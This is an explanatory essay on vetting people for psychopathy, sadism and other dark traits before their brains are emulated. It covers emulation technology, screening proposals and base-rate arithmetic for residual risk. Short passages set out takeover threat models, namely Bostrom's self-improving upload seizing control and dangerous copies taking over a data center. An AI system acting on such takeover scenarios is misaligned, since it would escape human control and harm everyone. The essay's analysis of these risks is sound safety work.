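# Screening people for dangerous dispositions before their brains are emulated

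## What would be copied, and which dispositions are dangerous

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modeling a particular person's brain in software, in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. The person whose brain is scanned is the template. Each running instance of the model is a copy, which starts from the template's saved state and then has its own experiences. No one has done this with a human brain. If someone does, the operator will be able to start as many copies as the hardware allows, and if the template is cruel or violent, every copy will start out that way too. A few writers have therefore begun to ask how to vet candidates.

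This screening concerns dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to feel and act in a certain way across many situations. Whether a scan would carry over a disposition depends on what the scan has to capture.

### How an emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent survey of the field. In the work it describes, researchers first record neurons firing in the living brain, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that pick up fluorescent markers of activity. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron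 signals to another.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain, because synapses differ in strength and neurons in excitability, and electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules responsible. Newer methods recover some of this molecular information. Expansion microscopy, for instance, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and molecular labels together. Modellers then write a program that represents each neuron and synapse, tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

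The slicing destroys the brain, so anything that examiners want from the living template they must get before the scan.

An emulation should preserve a person's character because it implements the same internal causes that produce the person's behavior, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from a simulation, which need only reproduce what the system does. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there is none.

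The argument about memory also applies to temperament. A man who hides his cruelty may leave a kind diary, and a language model trained on it would be kind too. But an emulation of him would run on whatever in his brain makes him cruel, even if he never wrote about it. It would also have his habits and memories at the time of the scan, including any skill he had at hiding things. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that replicating the human brain wholesale would replicate people's weaknesses along with their strengths. They add that a replica may behave in unintended ways if modellers get physical details wrong or if the replica receives different inputs, citing identical twins, whose lives can turn out very differently.

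All of this follows from the definition of an emulation, and no experiment has confirmed it yet. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave personality preservation out of their survey. They also expect recordings of single cells in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer much of how a person's neurons behave from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If modellers filled the gaps with typical values, a copy might differ in temperament from the original person, for better or worse. When vetting people, it is safer to assume that a dangerous character would be copied intact but that a good one might not be.

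### Where the technology stands in late 2026

A human emulation is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. People have fully checked 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Images of a complete human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Faster microscopes and AI that does much of the tracing have cut the cost per neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

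Most of the progress has been in small animals. Several complete fruit fly connectomes exist. The newest covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then ate. Posts that called it an upload went viral. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 simple neurons, wired according to a fly connectome. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals from a virtual body to the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons. A real fly has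 more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The few in the demonstration make the body turn or speed up, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the fly.

Eon Systems also wrote that internal state, plasticity (the change of synapses with experience), learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". So the simulated fly does not form memories, and hunger does not change how it responds to sugar. These gaps matter more for screening people than the borrowed legs do, because a copy of a person is supposed to change with experience, and moods and drives are a large part of a disposition.

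Other researchers were harsher. *The digital sphinx*, a paper on whether a worm brain can control a fly body, describes a brain-and-body model built on deliberately absurd assumptions. After training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), the model still produced lifelike behaviour. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the emulation research foundation Carboncopies called for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success. After the male fly connectome was released, hobbyists built many projects, including a fly that played a video game. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these projects worked and found that most of those whose code he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement. Convincing behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the modelled brain is producing it, and this would also be true of a pleasant and plausible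 emulated person.

The term "digital twin" is often used for very different kinds of work on human brains. A twin in the strong sense, as in IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), would recreate a single brain and keep its ability to learn and adapt. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University launched on 2 November 2026, has a different aim. Its scientists intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article also notes open questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility. The project's instruments are a powerful MRI scanner, which locates activity to within about a millimetre, and a wearable helmet, which measures the magnetic fields of neural currents millisecond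 by millisecond.

Both instruments record from outside the skull, and neither comes close to resolving a synapse. The team hopes that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will reach a finer resolution than either, but *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) presents this as a hypothesis. The team also plans to train the model on data from several people, so it would model how human brains respond rather than copy any one person's brain. The project had not yet recruited its participants on 11 November, when *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that it was waiting for ethics approval.

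张 (2026), in *总编辑圈点丨覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reported that an international team had fitted a personal brain model, or digital twin, to the MRI scans of each of 6,986 people from 16 countries. Each model has 90 connected regions, so each region represents roughly hundreds of millions of neurons. The team can use these models to estimate how active a person's brain is at rest and how excitation balances inhibition, and it found differences between healthy people and people with dementia. It has not yet tested whether a twin predicts how the person it models will change over time.

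Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away", while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years. These are loose guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on the problem, and further advances in AI could bring the date forward.

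### The dispositions at issue

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that psychologists commonly sort into two sides. The interpersonal-affective side concerns how a person regards and treats others, and includes grandiosity, manipulativeness, callousness, cruelty and lack of guilt. The lifestyle-antisocial side includes impulsiveness, quick anger, a lack of realistic goals, antisocial conduct and trouble with the law. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) covers both sides with 20 items, which a trained assessor rates from an interview and case files. The two sides often occur together, but a person can be high on one and low on the other, which is probably the most important fact about psychopathy for choosing a template.

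Sadism means taking pleasure in the suffering of others, so a sadist has a reason to hurt people even when there is nothing else to gain. A callous person will hurt someone who stands in the way, but has no reason to continue once that person is no longer an obstacle.

It is useful to distinguish reactive aggression from planned aggression. Reactive aggression is a heated response to a provocation or threat, as when a driver gets out of his car to hit another driver. Planned aggression is a means to an end, as when a robber picks a victim in advance, and the aggressor may feel no anger at all. Many real assaults combine the two. Reactive aggression fits the impulsive side of psychopathy, while planned aggression fits the callous side better.

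Researchers often study psychopathy and sadism together with narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance and a hunger for admiration) and Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation for one's own ends). These four traits are called the Dark Tetrad. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) use "malevolence" to mean very high levels of these traits. They discuss the harm that malevolent people could do in positions of power, especially with advanced technologies such as whole brain emulation.

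People who score high on one of the four traits tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that the traits share a common core, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and they can infer a dark factor in the same way from scores on egoism, spitefulness, moral disengagement and the rest. If the proposal is right, a test for one dark trait carries some information about the others, which would help a screener. But a common factor summarizes how traits vary across many people, so a particular candidate could still be modest, keep every rule and enjoy other people's pain.

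Althaus and Baumann doubt that the core of malevolence is simply a lack of empathy, a view close to one the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has argued for. Some psychopaths read other people extremely well, and autistic people, who tend to have less of at least certain forms of empathy, are no more malevolent than average. A screen that relied on empathy scores could therefore reject harmless people and pass manipulators who read others well.

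These traits also vary by degree. Many people flatter a superior or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike mildly embarrassed, very few would enjoy watching torture, and there is every gradation in between. If that is right, no natural line separates dangerous candidates from harmless ones. Screeners have to choose a cut-off, and the right one depends partly on how much power the copies will have.

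### Which dangers are easy to notice

Impulsive, hot-tempered candidates are the easiest to detect. By middle age they usually have a history of quarrels, lost jobs or arrests that acquaintances can describe. The trait is still dangerous in a template, because an outburst that happens once a decade in one person would happen often among a thousand copies.

A callous person with good self-control leaves much less evidence. Althaus and Baumann think that people who are high on the interpersonal-affective side of psychopathy and low on the other are probably more dangerous than people who are high on both. People are usually diagnosed after a crime or a personal crisis, so someone who avoids both has no reason to meet an assessor. The most capable will also see that exposure is the main threat to them and may pretend to have a very different personality, as many dictators did when they passed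 for selfless visionaries. Psychologists call it "faking good" when people answer or behave so as to look better than they are.

The argument here is stronger than the evidence. Most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, and Althaus and Baumann quote the magazine editor Kaja Perina, who concedes that researchers can only conjecture about successful psychopaths. Nobody knows how common these people are, and they may be quite rare. But it would be risky to assume they are rare among candidates for emulation, because any sensible first screening would remove people with criminal records and chaotic lives and leave in those who are callous and self-controlled.

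Sadism can stay hidden for a different reason. Acting on it requires a victim and some safety from consequences, and most people have little of either in ordinary life. A candidate may therefore have behaved decently for forty years because they lacked the opportunity to do otherwise. An unsupervised copy in charge of other emulations would have that opportunity.

Four sources of evidence could help tell such candidates apart. Researchers have used brain scans to look for differences in structure or activity associated with psychopathy and violence, hoping to find a measure that candidates cannot fake. Questionnaires, interviews and laboratory tests measure the traits more directly, but most depend on what the candidate is willing to reveal. Life records, such as convictions and employment files, cover years before the candidate thought of being emulated, and informant reports add ratings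 from people who knew the candidate then. Finally, examiners can watch candidates under strain for months, as space agencies and polar programmes do with isolated crews, on the theory that few people can keep up an act for that long.

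## Proposals for choosing whose brain to copy

Philosophers worried about whose brain would be copied well before anyone proposed a way to vet candidates. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom described a takeover by a "transcending upload" (an upload is an emulated person). An emulated mind is easier to improve than a biological one, because someone can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its design. An upload made smarter in this way may then find improvements that nobody else could, and each one makes the next easier. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become far more capable than everyone else, stop others from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself. Everyone's future would then depend on the wishes of one person, who might be very selfish.

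Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) was more concerned with groups. Copies of one template begin with the same memories and loyalties, which gives them unusually good reason to trust each other. Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group might override everyone else's values, though he thought it might also help solve global coordination problems. He called for shaping the early emulations through selection, testing and cultivation. Some of that testing would use the copies themselves, whereas the later proposals mostly try to judge the living candidate.

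### A procedure modeled on choosing astronauts

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) asks who should be uploaded first and proposes a procedure for finding that person. It claims that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, and compares choosing whose brain to copy to deciding what sort of god humanity would like. The argument that emulation leads to superintelligence is weak in places. For example, the paper expects an emulation to have a perfect memory, but also assumes that it will be indistinguishable from the original brain, which forgets things. Even without superintelligence, the choice of whom to copy matters if operators can run many copies and give them important work.

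Feygin and colleagues look at how people have been chosen for other unusual roles. They reject a popular election, which they think may work for a president because other institutions limit what the winner can do. They prefer the example of the early American astronauts, experienced pilots who volunteered and then trained for a year, including about 570 hours in the classroom. They want a training period for candidates too, partly so that the research team can get to know them. They adopt the Human Genome Project's rule that laboratory staff may not donate, since staff might feel pressure to volunteer. They also draw a warning about consent from the project, because donors could not later withdraw their DNA from the public database, and a template may be equally unable to withdraw a copy that is already running.

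The procedure starts with a worldwide call for volunteers, through as many media as the project can afford, so that people who lack access to one still hear about it. Each applicant has to read a description of uploading and its risks. They report their age, ethnic background, general mental health and any medical condition that affects the brain, and they write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. Staff then reject anyone under 21 or over 65, anyone who has suffered brain trauma and anyone who fails some other obvious requirement.

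The remaining applicants take a series of disposition and personality tests. Feygin and colleagues would deliberately make this stage a bit long and tedious to screen out people who are only mildly interested, and would have staff help applicants who cannot read. Based on the results, the team picks a manageable number of people to live with each other and with the researchers. The researchers watch how the candidates treat the people around them, teach the candidates skills useful in an emulation, and make sure they understand what they are agreeing to. Candidates can withdraw during this stage, which should last as long as the project can afford. The team then chooses the first template, or preferably several from different cultures, from those who are left.

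Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is friendly, compassionate, charitable, averse to conflict and hopeful about humanity. They also use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. They want people who value achievement, self-direction and stimulation, which research links to life satisfaction, and who also care about the welfare of others. They prefer candidates who care less about tradition and power. The research found almost no link between valuing power and well-being, so it gives little reason to avoid people who want power. A better reason is that such people might do harm with a thousand copies of themselves.

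Nobody has tried this procedure, and Feygin and colleagues do not estimate how many dangerous candidates each stage would miss. The tedious tests look like a mistake, because someone who hopes to gain immortality and enormous influence will put up with them, while a decent person with a job and children may well give up. Tests that ask applicants to describe themselves are also easy to fake, because anyone can guess that the project wants kind people.

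The period of living together is a better idea. Feygin and colleagues hope that it would let researchers see applicants "as they are naturally", although the applicants would know that they were being watched and what they stood to gain, and the experience of real crews will show how much this matters. The researchers' judgment is another weak point. Althaus and Baumann collected cases in which experienced politicians misjudged dictators they had dealt with. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman also got the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann admit that some of these remarks may have been diplomacy. But a research team that had lived with a charming candidate for a year could easily make the same mistake, especially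 since Feygin and colleagues want candidates who are good at understanding other people, as skilled manipulators also are.

The procedure also doesn't have staff interview people who knew the applicant before they applied. Feygin and colleagues want someone who has already shown a propensity to help others, but their only evidence from that period would be the applicant's own account and perhaps criminal convictions. Interviews with former spouses and employees would be an obvious addition.

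### Which exclusions track danger

Feygin and colleagues also list people whom the project should not upload:

- people with a conviction for any violent crime
- people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial, narcissistic and borderline personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- people with a significant brain injury, a past stroke, dementia or another degenerative brain disease
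- members of the research team and their immediate relatives

A violent conviction is the most direct sign of danger on this list. Antisocial personality disorder is also relevant because doctors diagnose it from a long pattern of behavior such as law-breaking, deceit, aggression and lack of remorse. Althaus and Baumann cite a study that found the disorder was more than ten times as common in a group of criminal offenders as in a comparison group. Of the offenders, 45% had convictions for robbery or extortion. However, the two exclusions overlap a great deal, and both mainly catch people whose misconduct is already known to courts or doctors.

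It is less clear whether to exclude people with narcissistic or borderline personality disorder. Narcissism is one of the Dark Tetrad traits, so a very narcissistic person would be a poor choice for mass copying, but a diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder does not imply cruelty. People with borderline personality disorder often have intense anger, unstable relationships and poor impulse control, which gives some reason to worry about reactive aggression. But many of them mostly harm themselves, and the disorder often eases with age. An assessor would learn more from how an applicant had treated other people than from the diagnosis alone.

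Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are on the list mainly because they are illnesses. Neither diagnosis involves callousness or pleasure in other people's pain. People with schizophrenia are somewhat more likely to be violent than the general population, but much of the difference is associated with drug and alcohol misuse, and most patients are never violent. A project could have other reasons to reject these applicants. If the template were prone to psychosis or mania, many copies might fall ill, and nobody would know how to treat them. An emulation of someone who is stable on lithium would need a model of what the drug does. These are good reasons for caution in a first attempt, but they concern the copies' welfare and reliability, and a project that cited danger instead would insult many harmless people.

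Much the same goes for brain injury. Damage to some parts of the brain can make a person more aggressive, but a stroke may leave someone with only a weak arm. The exclusion makes more sense as a technical precaution, because if a first emulation behaved oddly, engineers would want to know that their own mistakes were the cause. Candidates with dementia may also be unable to consent.

The ban on staff and relatives protects staff from pressure to volunteer and keeps researchers from having to judge their friends. It is unrelated to the danger that a template poses. It also conflicts with another of the paper's recommendations, that the first template be well versed in AI research, ideally one of several AI safety researchers uploaded together so that they can keep a rogue emulation in check. AI safety is a small field, and many of the best qualified candidates would know the people assessing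 them.

The list does not name psychopathy or sadism. Neither is a standard diagnosis in the main American psychiatric manual, so even an accurate medical record could omit them. These exclusions would rule out someone who sought help for bipolar disorder at twenty and has lived kindly ever since, but not a callous, self-controlled person who has never been arrested or seen a psychiatrist.

Feygin and colleagues concede that an emulation could turn out malevolent despite everyone's best efforts. They expect this to be manageable because they think researchers will have found ways to contain emulations by then, but they give little argument for that prediction.

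### Screening the first emulations for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann focus more directly on people who hide what they are like. They draw on the economist Robin Hanson's argument in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations would out-compete biological people and so come to shape the economy and politics. If he is right, the first emulations would have unusual influence over everything that followed, and even a few copied from a malevolent person could be disastrous. But by screening a small number of candidates at the start, the people in charge could also make malevolence much rarer in an entire new population, which nobody has ever had the chance to do with ordinary human beings.

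The argument depends on the first emulations keeping their lead. If uploading became cheap within a year, millions of unscreened people might follow, and the character of the first few would matter much less. Althaus and Baumann note that competition could later change the mix of personalities, even if the first emulations were well chosen. A firm that rents out copies might even prefer a ruthless template. Althaus and Baumann suggest that organizations today have shown little interest in testing for malevolence partly because a psychopathic or narcissistic employee can be useful to a company in negotiations, even if they are bad for everyone else.

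Althaus and Baumann want to screen candidates with "manipulation-proof" measures, which a clever candidate could not easily game by lying, as one can in an interview or a questionnaire. They consider ratings by former associates, background checks by private investigators, performance tests that conceal which trait they measure, and brain measures that might detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. They think none of these is ready. Associates can be fooled or bribed, the few performance tests they found seem to have low validity, and the brain measures would probably require substantial scientific progress. Manipulation-proof measures are therefore still a research goal, and a project that wanted to screen candidates now would have to do without them.

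Such a test could be useful even if people can already tell when someone is dangerous. Many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao early on, but Althaus and Baumann argue that a suspicion is easy to dismiss as slander and can be risky to voice, whereas a result from a test that everyone trusts would be common knowledge. If the main funder of an emulation project wanted to be the first template and a junior psychologist had a bad feeling about him, she would probably keep quiet unless she had stronger evidence to show her colleagues.

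### Misuse, discrimination and conformity

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, among several objections to their own proposal, that a government could use a test for malevolence to brand its political opponents as psychopaths. They reply only that every technology can be misused, which does not really answer the objection. Publishing the scoring rules and letting independent teams repeat the assessment would partly help, because a false result would then be harder to pass off as science. But dangerous candidates could also use the published rules to learn what to fake. Measures that candidates cannot control even when they know the rules would make publication less risky, which is another reason to want them.

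A second objection is that the tests discriminate, because they judge people by traits they were born with and cannot change. It might be fairer to judge people by what they have done. Althaus and Baumann answer that selection procedures already favor innate traits such as intelligence, and that people tolerate much more intrusion when the stakes are high. For example, a top-secret security clearance in the United States involves checks that few people would accept for a routine job. Investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbors, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph.

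This reply seems good for the first templates, because a rejected volunteer keeps their life, freedom and job, and nobody has a right to be copied a thousand times. It gets weaker as emulation spreads. Feygin and colleagues imagine a damaged planet on which uploading is the only way to survive, and being refused there could mean death. A project could defend a much stricter standard for its first ten templates than for its millionth, or for someone who wanted a single copy with no power over others.

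Tests would also wrongly label some harmless people as dangerous, which could ruin their reputations, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. A project could reduce the harm by never giving reasons for a rejection. Most applicants would be turned down because of age, health or a lack of places, so outsiders could not infer much from a rejection. Althaus and Baumann also mention the fear that testing for malevolence would encourage personality tests everywhere else. They reply in part that adoption need not be universal, since it would help if even a few companies or government departments used good tests.

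The most sinister possibility they discuss is that a regime that wants obedient subjects could select against rebellion and independence by relabeling these traits "antisocial tendencies." They raise this about genetic enhancement and do not apply it to emulation, but an operator who wanted a docile workforce of emulations could likewise call the selection a safety measure. Even well-meaning screeners might drift in this direction. Feygin and colleagues want a template who is "passive" and dislikes conflict. Such a person may be harmless when left alone, but ten thousand copies could do a great deal of damage by following a malicious operator's orders.

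For genetic selection, Althaus and Baumann would exclude only the extreme end of the distribution, such as embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits lie above the 99th percentile, and leave the average personality almost unchanged. They point out that very trusting people are easily exploited and that a little narcissism or Machiavellianism can be useful in business or politics. The same approach to choosing templates would reject people with very high levels of sadism or callousness, but would not rank the rest by how agreeable they are. The project could then draw lots among the thousands of people who passed, which would stop the operators and the most ambitious candidates from steering the result.

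### Emulating many people

Some people doubt that so much should depend on picking the right person. The question came up in the 2025 forum discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post that proposes a different route to emulation. Engineers would train a program to predict a living person's behavior, using recordings from the person's brain to make prediction easier, in the hope that the program would work as an emulation without anyone having to scan a dead brain. The post argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original.

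That may be reassuring for the original, but it is little evidence of how the emulation would treat strangers. *3. Uploading*, part of the forum essay series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, argues that uploads are not aligned with humans or with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. One commenter on the 2025 post made the same objection and gave examples, including a chief executive the commenter had met who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. A perfectly faithful upload of such a man would still be a dangerous intelligence.

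The commenter also feared otherwise decent people whose highest values include strict control over how others behave, and gave the example of ancestors who had religious freedom but left to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A sincere zealot may have normal levels of every Dark Tetrad trait and be generous to friends and neighbors. Such a person would pass tests for cruelty and might also get through a year of friendly communal living without raising concern. To catch zealots, screeners would have to ask candidates about their moral and political views, which is the kind of screening a government could most easily abuse.

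The post's author replied that the plan was to emulate a fairly large number of people, more than ten once the technology had been well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If some of them turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. A major advantage of this plan is that it does not require a perfect test. Enforcing norms this way works in ordinary life partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else combined. Among emulations, strength would depend largely on hardware. A sociopath with most of the servers could run more copies than all the decent templates put together, so the plan needs a way to limit how much computing power any one template's copies control. More templates also mean more chances that at least one is dangerous, even if each has less power.

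Another commenter expected the main problem to be that uploading would allow bigger differences in power than have ever existed. People could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them unnoticed, and the emulations could not rise up as citizens can. The author answered that nobody can predict in detail what such a world would be like, and that much planning would be done once uploading looked practical. Screening the people to be emulated would not help with this danger, because a sadist could own the servers without being emulated, so a project concerned about sadism would also have to vet its owners and operators.

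In a longer exchange about who would choose the first emulations, the author suggested that, if necessary, the first few batches could be people chosen for philosophical competence, so that early misconceptions would not become permanent. A third commenter feared that someone who controlled whole stars or galaxies would use them to do terrible things. The commenter agreed that careful selection would relieve the concern about misconceptions, but expected many people to oppose it because the chosen few would not represent humanity or share their views. The commenter thought atheists would be heavily overrepresented, because philosophical competence goes along with atheism. The commenter also asked why the first group would bother to upload everyone else once it had power, and the author could not promise that it would. If chosen, the author would probably try to upload "a lot of rationalists"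 next, meaning members of the online community around the forum, and would not try to seize sole control, though this might not reassure people outside that community.

The complaint about representation applies much more to some kinds of screening than to others. A project that rejected the most callous one percent of volunteers would still have nearly the whole range of human opinion to choose from. The pool would skew slightly toward women, since dark traits are more common among men, as Althaus and Baumann note. A project that searched a million people for the ten wisest would get a group that reflected the project's own idea of wisdom. Feygin and colleagues run into this problem even though they want ethnic and cultural diversity. They prefer candidates who care less about tradition, which Schwartz defines to include commitment to the customs and ideas of one's religion, so they would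 turn away many of the world's believers.

The author and the third commenter disagreed partly about whether politics could make up for imperfect selection. The author thought good governance of an emulated society could prevent the worst abuses, but admitted that the human record is mixed, since laws against animal cruelty exist alongside factory farming. The measures the author listed included choosing the first few batches of uploads carefully. The commenter thought uploading carefully chosen people was "somewhat ok" but much scarier than a long pause in AI development, partly because power might corrupt them.

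## How many dangerous candidates a screen lets through, and what copying does to the error

Any screen will pass some dangerous people. How much this matters depends on how good the tests are, how many dangerous people apply and how many templates the copies are made from. Doctors and security agencies have long calculated how far to trust a pass on an imperfect test. The same arithmetic applies to emulation, but the numbers it requires are much harder to find.

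### What a pass is worth

The base rate, b, is the share of dangerous people among the candidates before any screening. A test's sensitivity, s, is the share of dangerous candidates it catches, and its specificity, c, is the share of harmless candidates it lets pass. The residual risk, r, is the probability that a candidate who has passed every test is dangerous.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply, that 1% of them are dangerous, and that a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The test catches 80 of the 100 dangerous people and misses 20. It also passes 7,920 of the 9,900 harmless people. So 20 of the 7,940 people who pass are dangerous, and the residual risk is about 0.25%, or one in 400. In general, r is the share of dangerous people among all those who pass:

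r = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

The odds that a random applicant is dangerous are 1 to 99, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/c, which here is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. So a test that sounds fairly accurate cuts the risk only fourfold, and it turns away 1,980 harmless people. Someone who passes is very likely harmless, but mainly because 99% of applicants were harmless to begin with.

The values of b, s and c all depend on where the operator draws the line between dangerous and harmless people.

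Studies often report accuracy in other ways. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things rise and fall together. A standardized difference, or d, is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within a group. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous person scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the cut-off so that sensitivity equals specificity, these measures correspond as follows:

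| AUC | d | Sensitivity and specificity | r if b = 1% | r if b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% | 0.75% | 3.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% | 0.55% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% | 0.38% | 2.0% |
| 0.88 | 1.68 | 80% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% | 0.23% | 1.2% |

Raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.90 would be a very large improvement, but would cut the residual risk by only a little more than half. A base rate of 5% instead of 1% would multiply the risk by about five.

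The table omits correlations because they depend on the base rate. Scores on the 80% test would correlate with dangerousness at about 0.64 in a group where half the people are dangerous, but at only about 0.17 where 1% are. A decent test can therefore show a small correlation in the general population, and a test that shows a large correlation among prisoners can reveal much less about volunteers.

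### One template or ten

If a company hires a million people who have each separately passed a screen with a residual risk of 0.25%, it will almost certainly employ about 2,500 dangerous people. This is a familiar problem, and companies rely on auditors, police and honest colleagues to deal with it. If the company instead uses a million copies of one template who passed the same screen, there is a 99.75% chance that none of the copies is dangerous and a 0.25% chance that all of them are. The expected number of dangerous copies is still about 2,500, but if the template is dangerous, there are no honest colleagues among the copies to help deal with the problem.

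If the operator uses ten templates and makes 100,000 copies of each, the chance that at least one template is dangerous rises to about 2.5%. The expected number of dangerous copies stays the same. The chance that two or more templates are dangerous is about 0.03% if the errors are independent.

Whether ten templates are better than one depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of dangerous copies. Ten are better if 100,000 dangerous copies in a population of a million would do less than a tenth of the harm that a million would do. If they would do only 1% as much, because the other 900,000 would notice and stop them, using ten templates cuts the expected harm to a tenth. If they would do half as much, because 100,000 copies are enough to build a weapon or take over a data center, using ten templates multiplies the expected harm by five.

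The 0.03% figure is not very reliable, because screening errors may not be independent. If the test is worse than the team believes, it is worse for all ten templates. A manipulative candidate might also recommend friends who are like him. Recruiting the ten through separate channels would make such referrals less likely but would not fix a bad test.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the operator gives everyone who passed the 80% test a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second one catches 16 of the 20 remaining dangerous people and passes 6,336 of the 7,920 harmless ones. That leaves 4 dangerous people among 6,340, a residual risk of about 0.06%.

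But the same 20 people might pass both tests. In that case there are 20 dangerous people among the 6,356 who pass, and the residual risk is about 0.3%. This is slightly higher than after one test, because the second test removed only harmless people.

Another test lowers the risk only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining dangerous people than of the remaining harmless people. Here it has to catch more than 4 of the 20 dangerous people. If it catches 10, the residual risk falls to about 0.16%.

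Tests that can fail for the same reason tend to miss the same people. A skilled liar who passes a questionnaire has a good chance of passing an interview, since both rely on what he chooses to reveal. A former employee may bear a grudge or have hardly known him, but errors in her account have little to do with how well he lies to psychologists. Even a mediocre test is therefore worth adding if it fails for unrelated reasons. An independent test with a sensitivity and specificity of only 65% would reduce the residual risk from 0.25% to about 0.14%, while the 80% test that misses the same 20 people would raise it.

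Similar problems arise when several people judge one candidate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that averaging the judgments of independent examiners tends to cancel out their individual quirks. If examiners see each other's verdicts first, they will agree more but probably be less accurate. Precise scoring instructions can also reduce accuracy if nobody knows the best way to score, because every examiner then makes the same mistake. Researchers who live with candidates for emulation should therefore write down their assessments before discussing them.

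The residual risk also depends on how an operator combines the results. Medical screening often works in series: a patient who passes a cheap first test goes home, and one who fails it takes a more accurate test before anyone decides on treatment. This protects healthy people from unnecessary treatment. If an emulation project likewise rejected only people who failed two independent 80% tests, 36 of the 100 dangerous applicants would get through, and the residual risk would be about 0.38%, which is worse than with one test alone. The project should instead reject anyone who fails either test, which gives the 0.06% figure but also rejects 36% of the harmless applicants.

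Nobody knows how far the errors of real tests would overlap among candidates for emulation. The National Research Council points out that validating a combination of tests requires a sample that represents the people who will take them. Researchers would therefore need a group of dangerous people who are good at hiding it, and would have to know who they are. Without such a group, it is safer to treat 0.06% as the best case.

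### Why it is cheap to reject people

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a useful contrast because security agencies use it to look for rare and dangerous people, but mistakes about harmless people cost them far more. The National Research Council worked out what would happen if 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, took a test with an AUC of 0.90. This was a generous assumption, since the median in laboratory data was 0.86 by the National Research Council's count and the committee expected real screening to be less accurate. The last column follows from its figures:

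| Cut-off | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of spies among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.02% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 0.08% |

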